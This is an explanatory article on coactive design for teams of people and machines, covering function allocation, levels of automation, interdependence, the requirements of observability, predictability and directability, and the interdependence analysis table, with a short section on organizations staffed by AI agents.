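# Coactive design and the requirements of observability, predictability and directability in teams of people and AI agents

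## Human-machine teams, levels of automation and AI agents at work

Coactive design is a method for designing teams of people and machines. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and Delft University of Technology introduced it in 2010 and 2011, mainly with robots in mind. The designer starts with how the people and machines will rely on each other during the work, whereas engineers who automate a job usually start by deciding how much of it the machine should do on its own. From these dependencies, the designer works out which parts of the others' activity each party must be able to see (observability), anticipate (predictability) and influence (directability).

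A human-machine team is a group of people and machines doing work in which what each does depends on what the others do. Examples include an airline crew with its autopilot and a rescue robot with its remote operator. Engineers had been building such teams for decades before coactive design, which is easiest to understand as a response to their methods.

### Dividing the work

In the older approach, called function allocation, designers divide the work into functions and assign each one to a person or a machine. In *Coactive Design*, the first paper on the method of that name, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues trace function allocation to the early days of automation, when the aim was to replace a person wherever a machine could do the same task better, faster or cheaper. Designers needed a rational way to identify those tasks, so researchers in human factors, the study of how people work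 with equipment, tried to set out the general strengths and weaknesses of people and machines. The best-known attempt is a list that Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951, nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Such lists proved hard to apply. Jamieson and Skraaning recount that Fitts's group recognized that a proper comparison would need a whole research programme to measure how well people and machines carry out tasks. Nearly 35 years later, a reviewer named Price still found a "general weakness of applicability" in function allocation methods, because they assumed that designers would have large quantities of human performance data that they could calibrate to each new system's conditions.

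The approach has another weakness that better data would not have fixed. In *Coactive Design*, a later and fuller paper with the same main title, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) repeat a remark by the organization theorists March, Simon and Guetzkow that taking the assignment problem literally makes the problems of coordination vanish. A chart that gives every function an owner does not account for what happens when one owner's work runs late or turns out differently from what the next owner was counting on.

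### Supervisory control and the ten levels

The most influential way of sharing work with a machine is supervisory control, in which a person allocates tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it as a compromise in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people control underwater vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. Human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, steering a remote arm by hand was slow and clumsy, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do the job alone.

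In a system under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at about that time, for example, the operator recorded a short program for taking a nut off a bolt, in which the arm gripped the nut, turned its hand half a circle and pulled. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, returned to its starting position and repeated the turn. The operator started the program with a button, watched it run, and could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

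In *Automation*, a short later account of the field, Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening where necessary and learning from experience. He compared the study of this job to the study of management, and doubted that a single model could cover either. The National Research Council (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, observed that automation was creating more and more jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

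Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of levels of automation, which ranks how much a machine decides and does by itself. (Many writers call these "levels of autonomy".) The original was three pages long. Most people know the condensed version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which has ten steps from fully manual work to a machine that ignores the person. Five of the steps are enough to show how the scale works, using the invented example of a program that reorders stock for a shop.

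| Level | What the computer does | The shop's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | The shopkeeper counts the shelves and writes the order |
| 5 | Carries out its own suggestion if the person approves | The program drafts an order and sends it once the shopkeeper agrees |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The order goes out at noon unless the shopkeeper cancels it |
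| 7 | Acts, and then always informs the person | The program sends the order and reports it afterwards |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Orders go out, and the shopkeeper neither hears of them nor has a way to stop them |

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 report and found that its table set the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing who was waiting for whom. The condensed list of levels describes only the computer. Its readers also lost sight of a limit in the original title, which restricted the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", such as one reorder of stock rather than the running of a shop. Later researchers nonetheless applied the levels to whole activities and whole teams.

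In early supervisory control, the designer fixed the division of work between person and machine, and it did not change during the work. Because a machine may handle a task well at one time and poorly at another, engineers looked for ways to change the division as the work went on. They called this adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy or adaptive automation, among other names. In related research on mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the machine can start an exchange and take over the part it does best. Johnson and colleagues credit these approaches with insights, chiefly that control has to shift as circumstances do, but object that designers still focus on which party holds a task at a given moment.

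They make a partial exception for collaborative control, which the roboticist Terrence Fong proposed in 2001. Fong's robot navigated on its own but could ask a person questions as it went, and the answers helped it interpret its sensor data. The robot did not strictly need this help and carried on if none came. The person and the robot were working on the same task at the same time, which an allocation chart cannot represent because it assigns each task to one or the other.

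### The solo and the duet

The theory behind coactive design comes from the study of conversation. Herbert Clark, who studies how people use language, treats conversation as one kind of joint activity. In *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, he calls an activity joint when the people in it coordinate their actions in pursuit of goals they believe they share. Walking along a crowded pavement and sharing a meal both count. Research on coactive design emphasizes mutual dependence, defining joint activity as a sustained sequence of actions in which each party's actions depend on the other's.

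Clark's contrast between a solo and a duet, which Johnson and colleagues adopt, explains why this matters to an engineer. A musician may play the same notes alone or with a partner, but the work is different. Alone, the player can slow down for a hard passage without affecting anyone. In a duet, each player has to listen while playing, keep to a shared tempo, and give the other some warning of an entry or a pause. None of this is written in the player's part. Similarly, two dancers who go through the steps of a waltz in separate rooms are not waltzing, however well each dances.

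Johnson and colleagues argue that joint activity carries its own obligations, some of which apply even when a participant has no task of its own to do. It may have to help a struggling partner, or leave enough of a shared resource for the others. Most robot builders had tested whether a machine could do its task unaided, and assumed that a machine that could would also work in a team. But designers have to build in the behavior that meets these obligations, and they will not think of it if they look only at the machine's own task.

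### From team players to coactive design

Engineers and psychologists who studied cockpits and control rooms had come to a similar view after seeing automation fail its users. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers must build observability and directability into an automated system from the beginning. Observability, which here includes predictability, lets users see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability lets them redirect it fluently when they recognize a need to step in.

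Two years later, Woods joined colleagues from IHMC in a paper that treated predictability as a separate requirement. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) begins with what joint activity requires of people. Participants must be able to predict and direct one another. They must maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. They must also enter into what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together and to warn the others before dropping out. For example, a driver who switches on the hazard lights while rushing someone to hospital is warning other drivers that they can no longer count on the car to behave as usual.

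The ten challenges carry these demands over to machines. A machine fit for a team would have to reveal its status and intentions, interpret its partners' signals, negotiate goals, and help direct everyone's attention to what matters, without making coordination take so much effort that the others would do better alone. Klein and colleagues drew their cautionary cases from aviation. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can perform its assigned function well by compensating for the uneven lift, but the crew can't see that it is doing so. They may learn of the trouble only when the autopilot is close to the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control.

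People in teams can also leave each other uninformed, and they make an effort to prevent it. During an army exercise that the same researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display that everyone could see. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he telephoned to check.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues did not expect machines to meet the challenges soon. They wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. They thought a machine might one day take part as a young child or a novice does, with a literal understanding of language and little sense of nuance. Programs that converse fluently have since removed part of that obstacle, but a fluent program can still fail to report a problem it is having.

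Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who had both worked on the 2004 paper, were also among the founders of coactive design. In papers from 2010 and 2011, they and their colleagues turned the concern with teamwork into a design principle. They argued that engineers should decide what to build into a machine by considering interdependence, the relationships through which the parties manage their reliance on each other. Johnson and colleagues do not oppose autonomy, since a machine that can do nothing by itself burdens its team. But they remark that a completely autonomous human being with no skill at working with others would be "a useless pariah in ordinary society". They describe a progression from dependence through independence to interdependence, using drones as an example. Engineers first had to make the aircraft fly stably and follow a route, and then decide what they were willing to let it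 do unsupervised. Neither was enough once several drones and their operators had to work as one team.

These first papers introduced the principle and some of the vocabulary. The 2014 version added exact definitions, the three requirements, a step-by-step method and results from a robotics competition.

### AI agents and the organizations they might staff

In this literature, "agent" covers any artificial actor, and the first coactive design paper uses it interchangeably with "robot". "AI agent" now has the narrower meaning of a system that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to plan and act through software tools over many steps. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug may read the code, edit several files, run the tests, examine the failures and try again, working for minutes or hours before it reports back to the programmer.

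In an agent-staffed organization, AI agents carry out most of the work steps, while people set goals, check results and intervene. This is an end point that some companies are moving towards. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them for much of its own programming. People in such an organization have roughly the role of Sheridan's supervisor and perform the same six functions. The agents also depend on one another, and people may never see much of what the agents pass to each other.

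Coactive design developed in settings that typically had one operator and one robot, working on a task that both could see. Its founders intended it for systems that keep people in "close and continuous interaction" with machines, which they contrasted with systems built to take people out of the loop. The idea of interdependence can apply to more than two parties. But an operator can follow nearly everything one robot arm does, while a manager cannot follow hundreds of agents that closely, so success with one robot is weak evidence that the approach will work with hundreds of agents.

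The remaining questions are what coactive design requires of people and machines that share work, and whether an organization can meet those requirements when AI agents do most of the work.

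## Interdependence and the three requirements that follow from it

Coactive design is based on the difference between "dependent" and "interdependent", two words that earlier writers had used loosely and sometimes as synonyms. Johnson and colleagues define both, starting with what a single party can do by itself.

### Capacity and dependence

A robot that fetches a soda, for example, must plan a path to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles on the way, open the door and pick up the can. It must know where it is, where the refrigerator is and what the right can looks like. It also needs enough battery charge for the trip. Together these make up its capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do an activity competently alone.

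A party is independent in an activity if it has all the capacity the activity requires, and dependent if it lacks some of it. The terms apply to a specific activity in a specific context. A robot that takes two minutes to fetch a soda is independent when its owner can wait, but dependent when the owner wants the can within 30 seconds. The definitions don't refer to any other party, so a robot with a flat battery is dependent even in an empty building.

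In everyday speech, by contrast, one person depends *on* another. Johnson and colleagues use "interdependence" for that meaning, and they include ties that don't come from a lack of ability, such as permissions, delegated tasks and synchronized movements. A nurse may know how to give a drug but still have to wait for a doctor's signature because a rule requires it.

### Interdependence as a relationship

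Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the "complementary relationships" through which the parties to a joint activity manage their dependencies. They call a dependency hard if the activity requires it and soft if it is only an opportunity to do better. They found the common view of interdependence as mutual dependence, in which each party needs the other, too simple for the teams they had observed. Their definition combines two older ideas. In 1959 the psychologists Thibaut and Kelley described interdependence as a relationship in which each member has some power over the other, and in 1994 Malone and Crowston defined coordination as managing the dependencies between activities.

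Two invented cases show how interdependence differs from mutual dependence. Suppose one neighbour owns a ladder, another owns a drill, and each needs both tools to put up a high shelf. They are mutually dependent, but until they agree to share their tools, they have no relationship for anyone to support or improve. Two experienced pilots, in contrast, are interdependent even though either could fly the aircraft alone. They check each other's settings because two people catch more mistakes than one.

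The relationships are "complementary" because each party contributes something to the joint activity. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a train. The engine and the cargo car depend on each other, although most people would mention only the car's dependence on the engine. The car cannot move by itself. The engine can move without the car, but the train's job is to carry cargo from one place to another, and the engine relies on the car to hold the cargo.

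Without the job, the engine does not need the car. A designer therefore has to define the joint activity before looking for interdependence, and will miss some relationships if the definition is too narrow. For instance, if the job is defined only as pulling the train, the analysis leaves out the people who load the cars.

### How a remedy creates a new dependency

Each of these relationships exists for a reason, which may be a missing capacity or a rule like the one that makes the nurse wait. The designer provides a mechanism to deal with it.

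Johnson and colleagues use the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The person cannot see where to walk, so the dog leads the way. The person then needs some way to control where the dog goes, a need that exists only while the person relies on the dog.

Controlling the dog creates further needs, because the person has to use commands it knows and someone has to train them both. A list of what each party can and cannot do would include the person's inability to see, but not the need to steer the dog, which arises only from the partnership. Adding a capable helper to a team, whether a person or a machine, can therefore give the team more to coordinate.

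### Hard and soft dependencies

A dependency is hard if the parties must meet it for the work to happen at all, as when a cargo car needs an engine to move. It is soft if the work could go ahead without help but would go faster, better or more safely with it. Johnson and colleagues give everyday examples of soft dependencies, such as saying "I'm running late" or "Watch your step", mentioning that it has started to rain, or offering to pick up a friend's prescription on the way past the drug store.

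The same help can be soft in one context and hard in another. News of rain is useful but not essential to someone about to walk home, while a roofing crew that has just taken the tiles off may be unable to do its job without it.

Much robotics research at the time dealt only with hard dependencies. Johnson and colleagues suggest, from their own observations, that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies. Engineers can easily overlook these because a team that ignores them will still usually finish the job, and engineers who test only whether it finishes will not see the difference.

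Help can also go in either direction. Fong's robot relied on a soft dependency in which the person helped the machine by answering questions such as "Are these rocks?" Johnson and colleagues extend the idea to include help that the machine gives the person, and they apply it to every part of the work. One party may notice something for the other, suggest a different plan, or hold a door open.

### What each party must be able to do

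People and machines that rely on each other need to understand and influence each other. Johnson and colleagues divide this need into three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. Each depends on both parties, because a signal is useless if the other party cannot read it.

| Requirement | What a party offers the others | What it does with what the others offer |
|---|---|---|
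| Observability | Makes the relevant parts of its status visible, along with what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings | Notices and interprets the others' signals |
| Predictability | Acts predictably enough that the others can reasonably rely on its actions when planning their own | Takes the others' likely actions into account when planning its own |
| Directability | Lets the others direct its behavior | Directs the others' behavior, through orders, suggestions or warnings |

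A guide dog and its handler must each be able to observe, predict and direct the other. The handler feels through the harness that the dog has stopped, and the dog hears the handler's command. The handler can walk at a normal pace between kerbs because the dog stops at every one, and the handler walks steadily enough for the dog to lead. The handler directs the dog by telling it to turn left, and the dog can direct the handler by refusing to step into the road when a car is coming.

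Johnson and colleagues found the same needs in a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), who used different terms. In that study, a team of scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. They could not watch the robot carry out their commands, which made misunderstandings harder to sort out. They also had trouble working out why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some of its actions. The match is encouraging, although Johnson and colleagues made it after they had settled on their own three terms.

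### A sufficient amount

Johnson and colleagues argue that designers should aim to provide enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships that the work needs, rather than as much as possible. They warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) cites research on such harm in aviation, where interruptions contributed to accidents. Air traffic controllers asked pilots for information while they were going through a checklist, and the pilots then left out critical steps. The controllers were trying to observe the state of the flight, but their questions made the flight less safe.

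Improving one of these qualities can also weaken another. Klein and colleagues note that making a machine better at adapting to its user also makes it harder to predict. Similarly, if a delivery robot takes orders from everyone it meets, each person can direct it but none can predict when it will arrive.

A team has enough observability, predictability and directability when it has what it needs for the relationships that the designer has chosen to support. Designers use the interdependence analysis table to identify those relationships and work out the requirements from them. If the designer overlooks a relationship, the team may have too little of what it needs even though the design meets every listed requirement.

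### Observability, logs and explanations

Software engineers also use the word "observability" to mean the ability to work out what is happening inside a program from the records it produces, such as event logs. These records can help with observability in the coactive sense, but that also depends on what the other party takes in.

Klein and colleagues use what Clark calls a joint action ladder to explain the difference. When one colleague emails another, the recipient has to climb four rungs for their work to move forward. He must notice that the message has arrived, take in its contents, understand it and then act on it. He can fail at any rung. For example, he might open the message in a hurry among hundreds of others, see roughly what it is about and never read the details. A sensible reply shows the sender that the recipient has climbed the lower rungs too.

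Now imagine a system that records every step it takes in millions of lines that nobody can read. An engineer might call it fully observable, since the facts are all there. But its users have not climbed even the first rung, so in the coactive sense it is barely observable at all. (Nor does a false report make anything observable, however quickly people read it.)

A cockpit study by Sarter and Woods, which Klein and colleagues describe, shows that even a display in front of an expert may not be enough to make automation observable. In a flight simulator, pilots programmed the automation for an approach to one runway, including altitude limits at several points. A controller then moved them to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the change, the system deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the display.

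Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Twelve of the other 14 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits. A human copilot would have known that a change of runway did not cancel the altitudes, so the pilots had no reason to look for the missing indications.

"Transparency" is closer in meaning to observability but usually describes only the machine. In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) define observability as "appropriate transparency" into what an automated partner is doing relative to the progress of the task. They wrote the guide for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Johnson and colleagues also require the machine to be able to read the person. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that few machines could interpret their operators' signals with any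 real understanding.

Explainability also differs from observability. An explanation tells a person why a machine reached a particular result, often after the event, whereas a partner in joint work mostly needs to know the current state of things in time to respond. A driver using satellite navigation needs to know that the device has lost its signal, but has much less need to know how it calculates a route. The two overlap when a machine gives advice, because the person has to decide whether to follow it. McDermott and colleagues therefore include the sources and calculations behind a recommendation in their account of observability.

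### Predictability, reliability and legibility

A machine is reliable if it does its job correctly nearly every time, and predictable if it behaves as its partners expect, even if that behavior is wrong. If a kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too heavy, a cook who knows this can subtract 50 grams, but a cook who trusts the reading will get the weight wrong. A scale that is right nine times out of ten and far off the other time gives more correct readings, but the cook has to weigh everything twice.

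A party's predictability depends partly on what its partners know. A machine that errs in a predictable way can still meet the requirement, but its partners have to know about the fault and be able to correct for it, which adds to their work. The fault counts as a lack of capacity, because Johnson and colleagues consider reliability when they assess a party's capacity.

A skilled machine can also be hard for a new partner to anticipate. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on a few permitted hints. Each student played with another person and with two programs. One program followed rules derived from human play, and the other had learned the game by playing with the first. Attig and colleagues explain that programs that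 train with a single partner typically play well with that partner but make more mistakes and lose more games with anyone else.

People become predictable to each other partly through shared routines. Klein and colleagues point out that routines also make silence informative. If a nurse always calls out when a patient's pressure drops, the surgeon can take the nurse's silence to mean that the pressure is steady. Changing the conditions that trigger a machine's alerts may therefore mislead people who rely on the old pattern, even if every alert is accurate.

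Legibility is a narrower idea, from work by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) on how robots move. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups standing side by side. The direct path is predictable because an onlooker who already knows the target will expect it. However, someone who does not know the target may not be able to tell from that path which cup the arm is heading for. If the arm swings wide to the left at the start, its goal is clear much sooner, so the movement is more legible but less predictable.

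For simplicity, Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" for both ideas. This does little harm as long as the designer remembers that the two can conflict, and that the better choice depends on whether the partner already knows the goal.

McDermott and colleagues treat predictability as observability applied to the future, meaning that the machine shows its user what it intends to do and what will happen if things continue as they are. This helps, but a display cannot make up for erratic behavior. If a machine announces each surprising move only a second beforehand, its user still has no time to plan.

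### Directability, stop buttons and authority

A stop button gives a person one kind of influence over a machine, often an essential one. But after a crane stops with a load in the air, someone still has to bring the load down. Johnson and colleagues count orders and the assignment of tasks and roles as directability, as well as milder forms of influence, such as guidance, a suggestion or a warning that is likely to change what the other party does.

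These milder forms let a party direct others without formal authority over them. Klein and colleagues begin their chapter with a conversation between two anaesthetists during brain surgery. While the senior one was out of the room, the patient's heart slowed, and the junior one treated the problem so effectively that the heart began to beat too fast. When the senior doctor returned and remarked on the fast heartbeat, the junior replied, in effect, that it was better than a slow one. With that reply he corrected his superior's understanding of the case without giving an order, and the two of them could then look for the cause of the original drop.

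Conversely, a manager often has the authority to give an order but learns of the problem too late, or has no way to reach the person or machine causing it. Formal authority settles who may direct whom, but a designer still has to make that direction possible in practice.

A harder case is a delivery robot that will go to any address but ignores further instructions until it arrives. Klein and colleagues describe directability as deliberate attempts to change what partners are doing "as conditions and priorities change", and the robot falls short of that description. Whether this matters depends on the task. If each trip takes 20 seconds along a corridor, the person can wait and give a new order, so the robot may be directable enough. If a trip takes an hour across town, the person needs a way to turn it around.

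For McDermott and colleagues, directability means only that people can direct machines. A person must be able to stop a process, change its course, switch between levels of autonomy or take over by hand, because people are ultimately accountable for what the system does. This is a good reason to give people the final say, and it is compatible with the wider definition, in which machines can also direct people. A machine that warns its user is directing that user without overruling anyone. McDermott and colleagues also want machines to give such warnings, but list them under a separate theme, "directing attention".

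One mechanism may serve more than one requirement. Klein and colleagues discuss policies, which are rules on what a software agent may do. A separate program enforces these rules, so a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself from them. People can direct the agent by tightening a policy while the agent is working, and the limits also make its behavior easier to predict.

### Whether three are enough

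Other researchers divide the requirements differently. Christoffersen and Woods list two, because they include predictability in observability. Klein and colleagues list three, but with common ground instead of observability, which they treat as one way to build common ground.

In 2011 Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson, all founders of coactive design, described a longer list of eight traits of a good partner in joint activity, which Attig and colleagues summarize. McDermott and colleagues group the research literature into ten themes. The table below matches each item in both lists to the closest requirement, although a few items could fit more than one.

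| Where it fits best | The eight traits | The ten MITRE themes |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Observability; monitorability (letting others judge progress and see trouble coming); communicativeness | Observability; directing attention; information presentation |
| Predictability | Reliability | Predictability |
| Directability | Directability | Directability |
| Several of the three | Selectivity (attending to what matters most); coordination | Common ground; calibrated trust (knowing when to rely on the machine) |
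| A party's own capacity | Self-assessment (knowing one's limits) | Adaptability; exploring the solution space (generating and comparing options) |
| The designer's own work | | Design process |

Most of the extra items are more specific versions of the three requirements or results of meeting them. People can judge how far to trust a machine, for instance, if they can see what it is doing and know what it tends to do next. Self-assessment is harder to fit under the three requirements. However good its displays are, a machine cannot warn people that it has reached its limits unless it can recognize them, and a designer who thinks only about what people and machines exchange might not give it that ability.

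Johnson and colleagues make a similar comparison with the ten challenges from *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, and match most of them to the three requirements. Revealing one's status, interpreting signals and managing attention belong to observability, for example, and negotiating goals belongs to directability. They admit that they do not directly address the last challenge, limiting the time and effort spent on coordinating. This gap matters because every report a person reads and every instruction a machine waits for takes time, so a design could meet all three requirements and still take more effort than it saves. The sufficiency criterion discourages such waste but gives the designer no way to measure it.

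They argue for a short list because a designer can use it to work out the rest. A 2016 workshop paper, *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, calls the three "foundational" to determining what information people and robots need to share. An engineer told to establish common ground has little idea what to build, but can arrive at particular displays, behaviors and commands by asking who must observe what, who must predict what and who must direct whom. The paper supports the claim with its authors' own projects, on drones and at a robotics competition, and does not test the three against a longer list. Their experience suggests that the short list is useful but does not establish that it is complete.

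Longer lists may be better for other purposes, such as evaluating a finished system. Attig and colleagues turned the eight traits into a questionnaire with statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent could communicate its status to me". They tried it on the card players, on 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot and on 133 drivers who used a trip planner for electric cars. They report that it could distinguish better partners from worse ones. This suggests that people notice whether a partner has these traits, but it is not evidence that a designer needs to start from all eight.

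### The agreement behind joint activity

All of these lists assume that the parties are trying to work together. Klein and colleagues make this explicit in their two conditions for joint activity, which are that the parties' actions affect each other and that the parties intend to produce something together. The resulting commitment is the Basic Compact, which the paper on the ten challenges also describes. Besides warning the others before it drops out, each party must make itself reasonably predictable, acknowledge the others' signals and help repair misunderstandings. Each must also compromise on some of its immediate goals for the sake of the joint activity, and the parties must keep renewing the agreement.

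The parties do not need to share a larger goal. Drivers on a highway are going to different places, but each gives up a little speed or convenience so that all of them can travel safely. Even two people arguing angrily keep to the compact as long as both want the argument to continue.

Coactive design assumes, through the term "joint activity", that the parties intend to work together. Johnson and colleagues define interdependence only within a joint activity, and derive the three requirements from interdependence. The requirements themselves cover a party's abilities but not its intentions. A swindler who sends his client regular reports, keeps every appointment and follows instructions seems to meet all three requirements until he disappears with the money, even though he never intended to work with the client.

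It is unclear what it would mean for a machine to accept such an agreement, but Klein and colleagues describe limited success in getting software agents to behave as if they had. Researchers gave the agents an explicit model of shared intentions, with a general rule that an agent which fails must notify the others, so programmers no longer needed a separate rule for every kind of failure. William Clancey, a computer scientist whom they cite, objected to calling this teamwork. He argued that true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets a partner have a project of its own, and that machines are better described as assistants. Klein and colleagues sympathize with this view but keep the word "teamwork" because the comparison helps designers avoid unpleasant surprises. That is a sound enough reason to use the word in design, provided nobody treats programmed notifications as proof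 of commitment.

Even between people, the agreement is hard to arrange through someone else. Klein and colleagues adapt an example in which Bob does not know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. A third person tells Alice about the plan, but Bob never learns whether she agreed to it. When she takes a series of side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off on his own, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If they had spoken directly, Alice would have known to drive slowly and avoid complicated shortcuts, and Bob would have trusted her route.

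People who work with a machine are usually in Bob's position. The developers decided how the machine would behave, and its users learn this from a manual or from experience. When the machine does something unexpected, they have to guess whether it is still working toward their goal.

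## The coactive design method and its interdependence analysis table

Designers can spare users some of this guesswork by working out in advance what each party will need from the others. Johnson and colleagues' method for doing this has three processes. In identification, the designer lists the abilities a job needs, finds out who could help whom, and derives requirements for observability, predictability and directability. In selection and implementation, the designer chooses and builds displays, commands and behaviors that meet those requirements. In evaluation of change, the designer checks how each new piece affects the rest of the team's work.

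A remedy can create a new dependency, as the guide dog does for its owner, so the designer often has to return from the last process to the first. The designer tracks all this in the interdependence analysis table, which has a row for each ability the job needs and columns for the parties that might provide it.

### Building the table

To begin, the designer needs a breakdown of the job, knowledge of the team members and what they can do, and some idea of the conditions they will work in.

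The columns on the left list the tasks and subtasks. Engineers and psychologists were already making such breakdowns, which they called hierarchical task analysis. Johnson and colleagues advise going down to "an appropriate level of granularity" but give no rule for when to stop, and the choice affects what the designer will find. If "fetch a soda" is a single row, a robot that cannot open refrigerators fails the whole task. If the designer splits the task into finding the way, opening the door and picking up the can, the table shows that the robot needs a person only for the door.

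The next column lists the capacities that each subtask requires. Cognitive task analysis concentrates on the knowledge and reasoning behind a task, but Johnson and colleagues also include what a party must be able to sense, decide and physically do. To open the refrigerator, for instance, the robot has to find the handle, grip it and pull hard enough to break the seal.

The next columns describe alternative ways for the team to do the work. Each alternative has one column for the performer, which does the task, and one for each supporter, which might help. The designer can enter particular individuals, types of team member or roles. A team of one person and one robot has two alternatives, since either can perform while the other supports. Each additional member adds an alternative with that member as performer and a supporter column to every existing alternative, so the table grows quickly.

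The designer rates every performer and supporter with a colour. The last step is to list the requirements: who must observe what, who must predict what and who must be able to direct whom.

### What the colours mean

The table uses the same four colours for performers and supporters, but with different meanings. Most of the examples below come from Johnson and colleagues.

| Colour | Under the performer | Under a supporter |
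|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task, like a robot that finds its way around an office without help | Could make the work more efficient, like a robot that works out the shortest route faster than a person |
| Yellow | Can do the task, but not with complete reliability, like a robot that sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug | Could make the work more reliable, like a person who points out the mug |
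| Orange | Has some of the capacity but not enough, like a robot that can lift 50 pounds and has to move a heavier box | Must help if the task is to get done, like a partner who takes the rest of the weight |
| Red | Has no capacity, like a robot with no means of opening a door | Cannot help, so the performer has to work alone |

A performer's colour describes its own ability, while a supporter's colour describes what its help would do for the performer, rather than its skill. A strong warehouse worker is orange when a robot has a box that is too heavy for it, because the robot needs his help. The same worker is red when a robot is balancing on one leg across the room, because he cannot help it stay upright from there.

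The ratings are judgements, and Johnson and colleagues do not say how many mugs a robot may miss before its rating changes from green to yellow, or from yellow to orange. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, call the colours subjective but value the exercise because it makes the analyst think carefully about how the person and the machine interact. That is a fair reason to use the table as an aid to thinking, but a weaker reason to trust any conclusion that depends on one cell being yellow rather than green, since a second analyst might colour it differently.

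### Reading the patterns

Once the cells have colours, the designer looks for combinations. If the performer and supporter are both orange, the team needs the supporter's help, which is a hard dependency. If both are yellow, help is optional but would prevent some errors. If both are green, the performer can manage alone, but help would save time or effort. The yellow and green combinations are soft dependencies.

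If the performer is marked red, or is marked orange and no supporter can make up the shortfall, the team cannot do that part of the work in that arrangement. The designer then looks along the row for an arrangement with a different performer. The team can use different arrangements for different parts of the job, so a robot may do the walking and a person the recognizing.

The colours also help the designer find single points of failure, where the job depends on one party and nobody else can assist or take over. Suppose a warehouse robot reads faded labels correctly most of the time, and its supervisor cannot see the shelves. The robot is rated yellow, the supervisor is rated red both as a supporter and as an alternative performer, and every misread label will go uncorrected. The company could improve the robot's label reader. It could also give the supervisor a camera, which would improve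 the supervisor's red ratings without changing the robot's abilities.

Johnson and colleagues stress that, after identifying the possible interdependence relationships, the designer still has to choose which ones to support.

### A worked example: Fong's robot

Johnson and colleagues apply the table to Fong's robot, which asked a person for help as it navigated. The robot could avoid obstacles by itself but was not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive through one, so it is a yellow performer for that task. The person is a yellow supporter because they could improve the judgement by looking at the obstacle.

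If the designer decides to support this relationship, the robot has to show the person any obstacle so that the person can judge it. This is a requirement for observability. The robot also has to act on the person's judgement, which is a requirement for directability. Finally, the person must be able to rely on the robot to ask before it goes ahead, which is a requirement for predictability. Otherwise, the person would have to watch the robot all the time in case it needed help.

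If the designer had instead chosen to improve the robot's own judgement and leave the person out, none of these three requirements would apply. The requirements therefore depend on the designer's choice as well as on the colours in the table.

The robot's self-assessment should also have its own row, because the robot asks only when it is uncertain. If it confidently mistakes a rock for a clump of grass, it will drive on without asking, and the person will have no chance to correct it.

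### Choosing the mechanisms

Fong met the requirements with a handheld computer. Whenever the robot was unsure about an obstacle, the device showed a picture of it with a yes-or-no question such as "Can I drive through?", and the answer determined what the robot did next. The picture provided observability, the answer provided directability, and asking whenever it was unsure made the robot predictable.

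Johnson and colleagues choose a mechanism mainly by whether it is sufficient, and they say this one is. They note that others would also work. For example, a live video feed and a joystick would let the person see every obstacle and steer the robot, but would take up all of the person's attention.

Another criterion is whether one mechanism can serve several relationships. For example, regular progress updates from a robot can help both a partner who needs to know how the work is going and a partner who is waiting for it to finish. Beyond such general advice, the designer has to rely on invention and experience. Johnson and colleagues expect this part of the method to remain "more of an art than a science", so two teams could start with the same table and build machines of very different quality.

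### Why evaluation leads back to identification

Christoffersen and Woods used the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a designer can hand part of a person's work to a machine without changing anything else. Johnson and colleagues apply the same warning to every mechanism a designer adds. A mechanism may meet its intended requirement and still remove a relationship elsewhere, create a new one, or change what the parties need to observe, predict and direct.

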